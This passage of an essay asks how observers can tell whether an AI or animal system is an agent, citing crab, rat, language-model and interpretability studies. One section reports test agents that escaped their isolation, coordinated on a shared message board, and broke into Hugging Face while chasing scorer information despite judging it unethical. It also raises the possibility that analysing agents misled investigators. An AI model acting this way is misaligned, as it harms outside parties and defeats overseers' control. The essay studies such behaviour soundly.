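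How developers build a system may matter as much as how capable it is. A planner that consists of a written goal and a search program starts out close to AIXI, whereas a single network trained on thousands of tasks may acquire many separate tendencies. If that network could retrain itself, removing its short-sighted motives would serve its far-sighted ones. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their preferences, at least in their answers to hypothetical questions. If short-sighted motives resist change in the same way, the network may be unable to remove its own conflicts.

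## Whether signs of conflict in behaviour reveal an agent

If a trained network can't remove all its conflicts, some may show in its behaviour. An observer who sees a system hesitate, or give up one thing for another, may conclude that it is an agent. Biologists reason similarly about animals, with good reason. But much of what they call motivational conflict is a trade-off, and the reservoir planner makes trade-offs all the time.

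One argument starts from reflexes. A man who touches a hot stove pulls his hand back before he thinks, even if he drops something valuable. A simple reflex depends on the stimulus, not on what would be lost by responding. If an animal tolerates a stronger stimulus when it would lose more by escaping, something in the animal must be combining information about the stimulus and the loss.

### Hermit crabs that give up their shells

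Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, describes an experiment in which he and Appel gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs were in a kind of shell the species prefers, and others were in a less preferred kind. The shocks came every two seconds, each stronger than the last, and most crabs eventually got out. Those in the preferred shells left at 17.7 volts on average, and the others at 15.0.

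*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (Elwood, 2025) reports that the crabs' first visible reaction, a withdrawal or "shrug", did not depend on the kind of shell. The same crabs therefore showed, in one experiment, a response that looks like a reflex and another that took account of what they would lose.

In a second experiment in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) kept the voltage constant, giving some crabs ten 8-volt shocks, 20 seconds apart. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left shells of the preferred kind. Most crabs stayed in their shells, and the experimenters offered them a new one 20 seconds after the last shock. Shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to move into the new shell. They also reached it sooner and probed it less with their claws before moving in. In a later experiment, shocked crabs were still probing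 less a day after the shocks.

The smell of a predator also makes crabs less willing to leave their shells. In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016), the shock rose by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. When the water smelled of a predator, 41 per cent of crabs got out, compared with 80 per cent when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95 per cent when it had no added smell. The crabs that did leave went at about the same voltage in all three groups, although one might expect the predator's smell to make them hold out longer. The 25-volt limit may have hidden part of the difference, because crabs that needed a stronger shock counted as having stayed.

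Fish make similar trade-offs. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes fish that balance avoiding shocks against staying near a companion or getting food.

These results rule out a reflex that ignores the shell, but not every fixed rule. The rule "Leave at 15 volts, or at 17.7 if the shell is good" would reproduce the averages in the first experiment, and a thermostat with a second sensor could follow such a rule. Kenton and colleagues also require an agent to change its behaviour when its actions start to have different consequences.

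Shore crabs provide some evidence of an ability to adapt, though it seems narrow. Elwood describes an experiment that put them in a brightly lit tank with two dark shelters, one of which gave them a 10-volt shock every five seconds. On the second trial, crabs tended to return to their first shelter, even if they had been shocked there. On the third, the shocked crabs were more likely to switch. But in another experiment, crabs that had access to only one shelter at a time did not learn to tell the two apart.

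Whether the crabs feel pain is a separate question. Elwood describes the results as consistent with pain, not as proof of it. A crab is an agent in a thin sense if its internal states let it weigh a shell against a shock and the outcome guides what it does. Showing that it feels pain also requires an argument that it weighs them through feeling, as humans seem to. The planner weighs pumps against clay, so it would pass the first test, but that is no reason to think it passes the second.

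### Rats that look both ways

Hesitation is closer to what people usually mean by a sign of conflict. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* summarises an experiment by the psychologist Edward Tolman in which rats had to choose between a black door that led to a reward and a white door that led to an empty room. While learning, they turned their heads from one door to the other. Tolman called this conflict-like behaviour "vicarious trial and error" because the rats seemed to try out the options without moving towards either door.

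*The hippocampus and exploration* describes three phases of this behaviour in rats. They first choose at random without looking back and forth, then look back and forth often while their choices improve, and stop once their performance has peaked. The looking returns if the experimenter changes the rewards. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, the behaviour is common when two outcomes are nearly equal or the evidence conflicts, and disappears when a simple rule such as "always turn left here" is enough.

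The hippocampus contains cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. Brain recordings show that while a rat pauses at a fork, cells for places further along each arm can fire in sequence, as if the rat were imagining running down each one. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) damaged the hippocampus in some rats and gave others a sham operation. The reward kept moving between locations. Rats with an intact hippocampus looked back and forth more before they had found the new location than afterwards. The rats with hippocampal damage didn't show this difference, and they made less accurate choices.

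This is better evidence of agency than a threshold for leaving a shell, because it suggests that the rat works out what each action would lead to. But it isn't evidence of inner conflict, because Tolman's rats wanted one thing and didn't know which door led to it. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016), Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues reproduced the pattern in simulated rats that judged options by a single standard, which counted information as well as reward. These rats deliberated early in learning and later acted from habit, though they never had two motives to reconcile.

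A rat that runs straight to a door may have learned which one to choose, or it may be choosing at random. An observer can tell which by checking how often the rat finds the food, and by swapping the rewards to see whether it starts looking again. The planner could hesitate in an equivalent way during the night between the court's ruling and the surveyors' departure, but its neighbours would see no head movements.

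Humans also hesitate in ways that may reveal inner conflict. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* found that people in a virtual navigation task paused longer and turned back and forth more when an offer was close to the worst they would accept, and when they acted against their own preferences, for example by skipping something they valued highly. Hesitation over a borderline offer could be slow calculation. Hesitation when acting against a preference is more likely to be inner conflict, although someone who skips a good offer may be hoping for a better one.

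### Conflict in the words of a language model

A language model might show signs of conflict without having the motives behind them, because it was trained on many descriptions of people who are torn, tempted or afraid of pain. This explanation can't apply to hermit crabs, which weigh avoiding electric shocks against keeping their shells.

This makes the signs much weaker evidence. As with the planner's lack of hesitation, a behaviour hardly changes the odds that a system has the motives if systems without them are about as likely to show it.

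Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the animal experiments for nine language models. They told each model to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, which equalled the number it chose. Without any penalty, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The experimenters then told the models that choosing 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, described either by a number from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second version, they said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They tested each intensity level 50 times.

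Four models made at least one trade-off, in which most of their answers switched once the pain or pleasure was strong enough.

| Model | Pain, in numbers | Pain, in words | Pleasure, in numbers | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched | Switched | Switched |
| GPT-4o | Switched | No switch | Switched | Switched |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched | Switched | No switch | No switch |
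| GPT-4o mini | No switch | No switch | No switch | Switched |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very sensitive to pain on the numerical scale, where each extra point of pain cut its odds of choosing 3 by about 94 per cent. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain and preferred points to any amount of pleasure.

Some answers suggest that the models responded to the associations of words rather than to a scale of intensity. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain for one more point. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three quarters of runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in fewer than a tenth with "excruciating" pain. It also refused many offers of intense pleasure, sometimes saying that it didn't want to endorse addictive behaviour. Keeling and colleagues suspect that many of the fixed preferences come from training models to be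 harmless, which favours avoiding pain, and helpful, which favours gaining points.

The experiment shows that some models represented the motivational force of pain in enough detail to weigh it against points. Keeling and colleagues leave open whether these representations motivated the models or only helped them imitate someone whom pain would motivate. They didn't present the game as a test for sentience, and they think trade-offs are weaker evidence of feeling in language models than in animals. The penalties were also imaginary, so nothing happened to a model that chose 3, whereas a crab that leaves its shell is exposed.

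Later experiments gave the choices some consequences. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let Claude models move around a virtual environment and choose what to read there, then attached costs and rewards to the options. The models' stated preferences often matched where they went, though more reliably for some models than for others. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, models had to start on the task they chose. Such consequences make it harder to dismiss a preference as mere talk, but a model can also imitate a person who acts on her preferences, so neither experiment rules out imitation.

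The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 describes "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer to a maths or science question but kept writing down another. Its output would point out the mistake, correct it and then repeat it, in language that sounded confused or distressed. In one case, the training had been rewarding the wrong answer.

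The distressed language is weak evidence of distress, because people write that way when they keep making the same mistake. The switching between answers is more informative, because it has a plausible cause other than imitation. The model's calculation favoured one answer and its training favoured the other. This may be a real inner conflict between processes, much like the one people experience when they try to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. Researchers could test this explanation by correcting the reward and checking whether the switching stops. But even a confirmed conflict wouldn't show that the model is an agent, because two calculators that give different answers and take turns controlling one display would also switch back and forth.

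### A recommender that nobody notices

Relying on signs of conflict can also cause people to miss a system that pursues a goal effectively. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* discusses a program that recommends videos and has learned to maximise how long people watch. It has no body of the relevant kind, does nothing until someone opens the app, and can't reflect on its goal. Viewers see only a list of videos, not movements like those that led people to see characters in a film of cardboard shapes. Yet the program adapts to each viewer and can choose a series of recommendations for their combined effect.

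Crook separates recognising an agent from coping with one, which he calls "negotiating" its agency. People recognise agents partly by their bodies and by movements they start themselves. Coping with an agent means still achieving one's own goals while dealing with it, which is harder if the agent learns quickly and adjusts its behaviour. When people meet animals, they usually do both. A runner who meets a growling dog recognises it as an agent at once and slows down or takes another path. A viewer who doesn't recognise the recommender as an agent has no such prompt to be careful.

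According to Crook, this mismatch helps to explain a harm only under four conditions:

1. The person suffers the harm because she acts against goals she has chosen on reflection, such as getting enough sleep.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her doing so.
3. The harm would have been smaller without the system's agent-like abilities.
4. The harm would have been smaller if she had recognised the system as an agent.

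Crook makes a reasonable case that the first three apply to compulsive use of video and social media. Many people report spending more time on these platforms than they want to, and a 2018 study he cites linked recommender systems to excessive watching. He admits the fourth is the most contentious. His evidence for it is that people respond differently to a system depending on how it is described. This doesn't show that recognising a recommender would make them watch less.

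Crook hopes that clear cues of an agent would make people more careful, but there is some reason to doubt it. Many people say that "the algorithm" is trying to keep them watching, and they go on watching. Crook can reply that he means the quick, automatic recognition people have when they see an animal, not something they know on reflection. Researchers could test this by giving some viewers a visible character that appears to pick the videos, then comparing how long they and other viewers watch. A friendly character, however, might make viewers trust the system more.

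A system can also show signs of conflict because they help it reach its goal. If viewers stayed longer after reading "We weren't sure about this one", the recommender could learn to display that message. The planner could appear to agonise over a flooded valley if this persuaded objectors to accept a lower price.

### Tests that do not wait for conflict

To test whether a calm system is an agent, an observer can interfere with it instead of waiting for it to hesitate, for example by blocking its usual route, as the court did to the planner. But a program with a stored list of alternative sites would also have moved on to the next one, so an obstacle that nobody could have planned for is a better test.

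The engineers could also test the planner by changing the payoffs. They could double the price of clay and see whether it looks for another material. By raising the price in steps, they could find out how much it will pay, as Elwood and Appel found out how much shock a crab would take to keep a good shell. Rats passed a test of the same kind when they stopped pressing a lever after the food it delivered had made them ill.

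*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes similar tests of an agent that had to find its way through a grid. The agent did about as well when the experimenters altered the grid without making it harder, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised a route. It could also handle intermediate goals on the way to the final one. But it did worse on harder grids, and things that looked like goals but had nothing to do with the task affected its behaviour, which suggests that it was partly following the appearance of a goal.

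As with the paralysed mouse, failure on a harder grid may reflect a lack of ability and not the lack of a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. They first test the model on parts of a task and work out how well it could do on the whole. They then compare this with how well it does. In simplified form:

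goal-directedness = (actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (result its abilities allow − result of acting at random)

Suppose that acting at random earns 10 points. A model that earns 50 points but has the ability to earn 90 scores 0.5, because it gains 40 of the 80 points it could earn above the random result. A weaker model that also earns 50 points scores 1, because 50 is the most its abilities allow.

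Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, thinking carefully and carrying out plans. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, and urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. But combining abilities may itself be an ability, so a model that scores low and seems unwilling may actually be unable to combine the abilities it has. For example, a model that can measure a block accurately and compare two numbers may still lose track when it has to measure twenty blocks and remember the tallest.

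### What a record of behaviour leaves open

Even an observer who knows a system's goal can't always predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot and colleagues (2025) prove how much remains uncertain. They assume that the system chooses its actions using a model of the world that fits everything observed so far, and ask which choices in the new conditions are consistent with at least one such model.

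In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the planner has used pump A for 100 weeks and pump B for another 100. The river was cold in 60 weeks of each period. Pump A worked well in 50 of its cold weeks, and pump B in 30. A new dam upstream will soon keep the river cold all year, and the engineers want to know which pump the planner will use.

Either choice of pump is consistent with the record, although pump A seems the obvious one. The cold weeks may have differed from the others in some way that nobody recorded, such as how much silt the river carried, so the record doesn't show how either pump would have done in the 40 warmer weeks if the water had been cold. In the planner's model, pump A could fail in all of those weeks or work in all of them, so its expected success could be anywhere from 50 to 90 weeks in 100. The range for pump B is 30 to 70, which overlaps with pump A's.

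More data of the same kind would not help, because 40 per cent of the new weeks would also be warm. If the river had been cold in 95 weeks of each period, with pump A working 80 times and pump B 50, the ranges would be 80 to 85 and 50 to 55, and the engineers could make a firm prediction. One of Bellot and colleagues' proofs similarly constructs a model that matches the record but assigns extreme outcomes, 0 or 1, to the unobserved cases.

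The same gap makes it hard to infer a goal from a surprising choice. If the planner picks pump B because it believes silt will ruin pump A, an observer might wrongly conclude that it has stopped trying to store water. She could tell the two explanations apart by cooling the water in some warm weeks and letting the planner see how both pumps perform.

### Why AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their conclusions.

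The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, in which each had to retrieve a secret code by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test scored them, rather than trying to steal the answers.

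Three kinds of evidence support this. The agents discussed the scoring at length in their messages and recorded reasoning. They had also worked out within hours how to produce the codes, so stolen answers would have added little. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code obtained improperly. Finally, their interest in Hugging Face depended on what they found there. One agent that coordinated many others hoped for a link to the computers that ran the test, and seemed to lose interest when a search found none. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so it may just have reached the end of its run.

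The agents' belief about the scorer was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. Their belief about the scorer can therefore explain what they did, though the scorer itself can't. The planner that keeps pumping water behind a cracked dam is a similar case, and both are good evidence of a thin psychology.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This looks like a crab giving up its shell, except that the agents did it to help each other. However, the agents that recruited volunteers often chose ones that had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances, so many volunteers had little to lose. One researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases,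 so they may have been following what they took to be instructions.

The agents' recorded reasoning contained signs of conflict too. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. Of 533 agents already using the message board, over 90 per cent quickly took part. The scruples they recorded may have reflected a real motive that a stronger one outweighed, or may just have resembled what people write before doing something wrong. An experimenter could investigate this by making the expected harm more serious and seeing whether fewer agents joined, as fewer crabs left their shells when they smelled a predator.

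METR couldn't run experiments like this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most too long for a person to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The analysing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR couldn't rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading.

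A simulated version of the incident could test the motive more directly. The experimenters would tell the agents, truthfully and convincingly, that nobody would check how they had obtained the codes. If METR is right, most of the agents should submit their codes and leave Hugging Face alone.

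## What to look for inside a system that shows no conflict

Suppose the engineers can read every number in the reservoir planner's software. They first look for rival drives, such as one state that pushes towards buying clay and another that pushes against it. If the planner has a single standard, they will find none. But they would also find none in a timer that opens a sluice every night, so they can't tell from this whether the planner is an agent.

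They could look for the parts of a thin psychology instead.

| What to look for | What it would do in the planner | Where it occurs without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the world | Predict how a dam would change the water level | A flood forecast |
| A represented goal | Set which outcomes count as success | A note that reads "fill the reservoir" |
| A search over plans | Compare one series of purchases with another | A route finder whose routes nobody follows |
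| A link to action | Make purchases depend on the other three | A timer wired to a sluice, which has the wiring but nothing to connect |

Finding one of these doesn't show that the system has the others. For example, the planner might contain an excellent forecast of the river that its purchasing software never uses.

### Inferring a model from what an agent can do

Engineers may be able to infer that a system has a world model without examining its internals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. They use "world model" to mean an estimate, for each situation and action, of how likely each next situation is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term loosely, for anything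 from a learned simulator to a program that generates video.

Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.
- Someone can give the agent any goal with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

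The proof uses the agent's choices to measure what it has learned. Suppose a pump starts 70 per cent of the time, but the engineers don't know this. They give the planner a choice of two goals. It can press a green button and then get the pump to start at most r times in ten attempts, or press a red button and then get it to start more than r times. When r is 6, the red option has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a good planner presses red. When r is 7, the green option has a 62 per cent chance, so the planner presses green. The engineers see the switch at 7 and estimate that the pump starts about seven times in ten. They can reconstruct the planner's whole model by asking similar questions about every action in every situation.

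An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt with the pump adds two steps to the goal, and the button adds one. If δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.16 after ten attempts and 0.016 after a thousand. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it often fails.

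Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate results need no such model. To start a pump on the next try, an agent has to know which pump is more likely to start, but not how likely. The theorem is therefore most informative about agents with distant goals.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about success. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

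*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole state. An agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent and reveal nothing about the pump, so the extended proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternative sequences of steps are enough to recover the model. But he warns that the result may fail if agents are penalised for taking too long, because his proof for agents that can't see the whole state lets them wander at random until they reach the right state. The planner has a thirty-year deadline, so this warning may apply to it.

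### Why this supports only a thin psychology

A model of what actions lead to has many of the functions of beliefs, so the theorem supports attributing part of a thin psychology to capable agents. It doesn't support attributing a human-like psychology to them, because none of its assumptions involves emotion, temptation or self-reflection, and the original proof is about agents that never waver.

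Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A giant table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, because the engineers could ask it the same questions about the pump. The theorem therefore can't distinguish Block's lookup machine from a system that works out its answers.

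It also assumes that somebody supplies the goals, so it could apply to a rented planning model that has no goals of its own. The engineers have to look inside a system to learn whether it uses its model, and for what.

### Reading maps and plans from a language model

Researchers often look inside a network with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The model was given a whole grid as text, with 7 to 15 squares a side, and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The probe had to predict what was in a square from the square's coordinates and the model's activity at the end of the prompt.

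On 11 by 11 grids, the best probe classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler probe that could only take a weighted sum of the activity. The decoded maps were blurred because the best probe usually found the goal but also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position.

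These maps can help explain the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent were right on the decoded map. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, when it may have been heading for the wrong square. Some of these matches could be luck, since only four moves are possible. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map (about 87 per cent against 82.5), so the map leaves out some of what guided them.

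The researchers trained another probe to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. Using activity from after the model had reasoned in words, the best probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It predicted longer sequences better using activity from before the reasoning, getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. This is some evidence of a plan, but paths often run straight for several squares, so a probe that detected only the next direction could also do better than chance.

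The timing of the probe matters too, because someone who looked only at the moment of action could miss much of the map. The probe's accuracy on the map fell from about 75 per cent before the model reasoned to 60 per cent afterwards. The researchers suggest that reasoning moves the model's focus from the layout of the grid to the next action.

The study also found a possible rival drive. In one set of 100 runs, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicted with an association, learned in training, between keys and progress in games. This would be inner conflict if the association acted as a separate motive. But the model may instead have had one goal and a false belief that the key was necessary.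 To decide between these explanations, a researcher could look for a state that represents the key as necessary, change it, and see whether the detours stop.

### From decoding to intervention

Decoding shows that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the planner's processors run hotter when it compares dams than when it compares pumps. An engineer with a thermometer could tell which it was doing, yet cooling the processors slightly would not change what it bought. A probe can also do some of the computation itself. If the probe learns to calculate a route from the positions of the walls, it will find a "plan" in a network that has only recorded the walls.

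An intervention tests whether the information in a system's internal state affects its behaviour. The researcher changes the state, leaves the outside world alone, and checks whether the system acts as if the world had changed to match. Suppose a planner has a state that seems to represent a dam as sound. If engineers change that state to represent the dam as cracked, the planner should stop pumping water behind the dam.

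In a preliminary version of this, the GPT-OSS-20B researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid with the agent or goal in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only in the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. It is therefore still unclear whether the decoded maps and plans drive the model's behaviour.

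### Plans in a box-pushing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had more success with a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game.

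Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They looked for evidence of all three.

To find plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed these answers itself. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

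The evidence that the network evaluates routes comes largely from watching them develop. In some puzzles, it first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It also extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. When the experimenters made the player stand still for five moves, the decoded routes predicted its later moves more accurately. This fits a search that improves with time, but the examples of replaced routes are less conclusive than the tests of whether plans guide action.

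For those tests, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. A probe had learned a list of 32 numbers for each answer it could give. Adding one of these lists to the network's activity at a square should make the network represent that answer there. They added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for a direction leading onto the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size. Each figure comes from 200 puzzles, averaged over five sets of numbers.

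| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's numbers | Player's route: random numbers | Box's route: probe's numbers | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random numbers, but the probe's numbers did better on average in every layer. This is good evidence that the plans guide the network. The network still put the boxes on the targets, so the intervention seems to have changed its plan without changing its goal. The experiment did not find a separate state that represents the goal.

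Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test can be circular. They argue that expecting a system to respond sensibly when someone changes its representations already assumes that it has a model of cause and effect. But the Sokoban network could have ignored the changes or become stuck, which would have counted as evidence against the claim that it plans.

Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during its first 50 million moves of training. Copies whose routes the probes could read more accurately also benefited more from extra computing time. This supports the claim that the routes are part of a search. But the result comes from one small network whose internal grid matches the board square by square, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

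### Redirecting a mouse in a maze

In an earlier experiment, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to find a goal in a network that steers a mouse through mazes (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When experimenters later put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

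In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, predicting from three measures of distance whether the mouse would go to the cheese was right 82.4 per cent of the time, while always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby. This pattern fits shard theory, in which learned motives become active in particular situations, but a single rule that gives more weight to nearby cheese could produce the same choices, so the pattern isn't clearly inner conflict.

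Midway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 128 grids of activity values laid out like the maze. Eleven of them were most active where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced the values in these eleven with values from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11 per cent. The researchers could also often draw the mouse towards a chosen spot by raising one of the 32,768 values, though this didn't work everywhere.

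Mini and colleagues describe this as the first time anyone had located a goal inside a trained network of this kind, but what they found may be closer to a belief about where the cheese is. The edit may have changed where the network represented the cheese without changing what it was seeking. To show that they had found a goal, the researchers would have to make the mouse seek something else, such as water, while it still represented the cheese in the right place.

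### Goals with no single location

The maze network also shows why a search in one place can miss a goal. Changing all eleven sheets redirected the mouse slightly better than changing one, raising the average score from 0.647 to 0.695. The score was based on how likely the network was to take each step towards a chosen square. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. An engineer who disabled one sheet and saw the mouse still go to the cheese might have wrongly concluded that the sheet had nothing to do with its goal.

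GPT-OSS-20B changed its moves only when the researchers changed every layer. A goal may be spread over so many weights that no small edit will reveal it, even though the goal affects everything the network does.

Goals can also be spread over several programs. If the planner consists of a goal file, a rented model and contractors, the engineers should test the connections between them. They could cut the link between the file and the model and see whether the purchases stop following the goal. If the model kept buying clay with the link cut, it would have a goal of its own or a copy of the one in the file.

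Part of a plan may exist only in the messages agents send each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a shared message board, so a researcher who examined only one agent's weights would have missed much of what the group was doing.

### A condition based on how a system processes information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a condition that researchers could check without finding a particular belief or goal. They argue that behaviour alone can mislead, since even a skilled poker player may lose through bad luck. They sort systems by how the system transforms its input:

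- Class I systems react without memory. Apart from noise, one could work out the input from the output. A simple reflex is an example.
- Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs can affect the response, but the rule for combining past and present never changes. Some electronic filters work this way.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. A hearing aid that adjusts its amplification based on what it has just played might qualify for Class III, and few people would call it an agent. The condition doesn't require emotion or inner conflict, so the planner could meet it by learning from its mistakes.

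The condition is harder to apply to a network that has stopped learning. The Sokoban network's weights stay fixed while it plays, and only its internal activity changes. If the weights are the rule, the network belongs to Class II and can't be an agent, even though it forms plans and acts on them. If the rule is whatever currently turns the board into a move, the network changes the rule whenever it revises a plan, and may belong to Class III. Kenton and colleagues' test raised the same question about what to count as a policy.

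Kagan and colleagues object to making agency depend on an observer's frame of reference, but their classes seem to depend on how someone describes a system. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in Class II. The difference may be that some thermostats need to remember whether the heating is already on. Even so, the Sokoban network is a reason to doubt that the condition is necessary. The network has much of a thin psychology, but the condition, on its most natural reading, excludes it.

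### What would count against agency

Failing to find a goal inside a system, like seeing no hesitation, is evidence against agency only if an agent would probably have produced a different result. Researchers can check this by training networks with known goals and counting how many their method finds. If it finds only two in ten, a failed search should barely change the odds that the planner has a goal.

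If the planner passed a wide range of Richens and colleagues' multi-step tests but the engineers found no world model inside it, the theorem gives them reason to suspect their probes. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a predictive model, so the lack of one is no evidence against its agency.

Interventions can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the engineers find states that track the water level, the condition of the dams and the goal. They change each one, separately and then together, by enough to make the current purchases pointless. They also check that no copy elsewhere has kept the old values. If the planner keeps buying the same things on the same days, those states only record information and don't guide what it does.

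The engineers might then find a timetable of purchases written before the planner was switched on, and discover that changing an entry changes what the planner buys. If the planner also kept to the timetable after they told it that the quarry's clay dissolves in water, they would have good reason to conclude that it isn't an agent, and to check whether whoever or whatever wrote the timetable is one.
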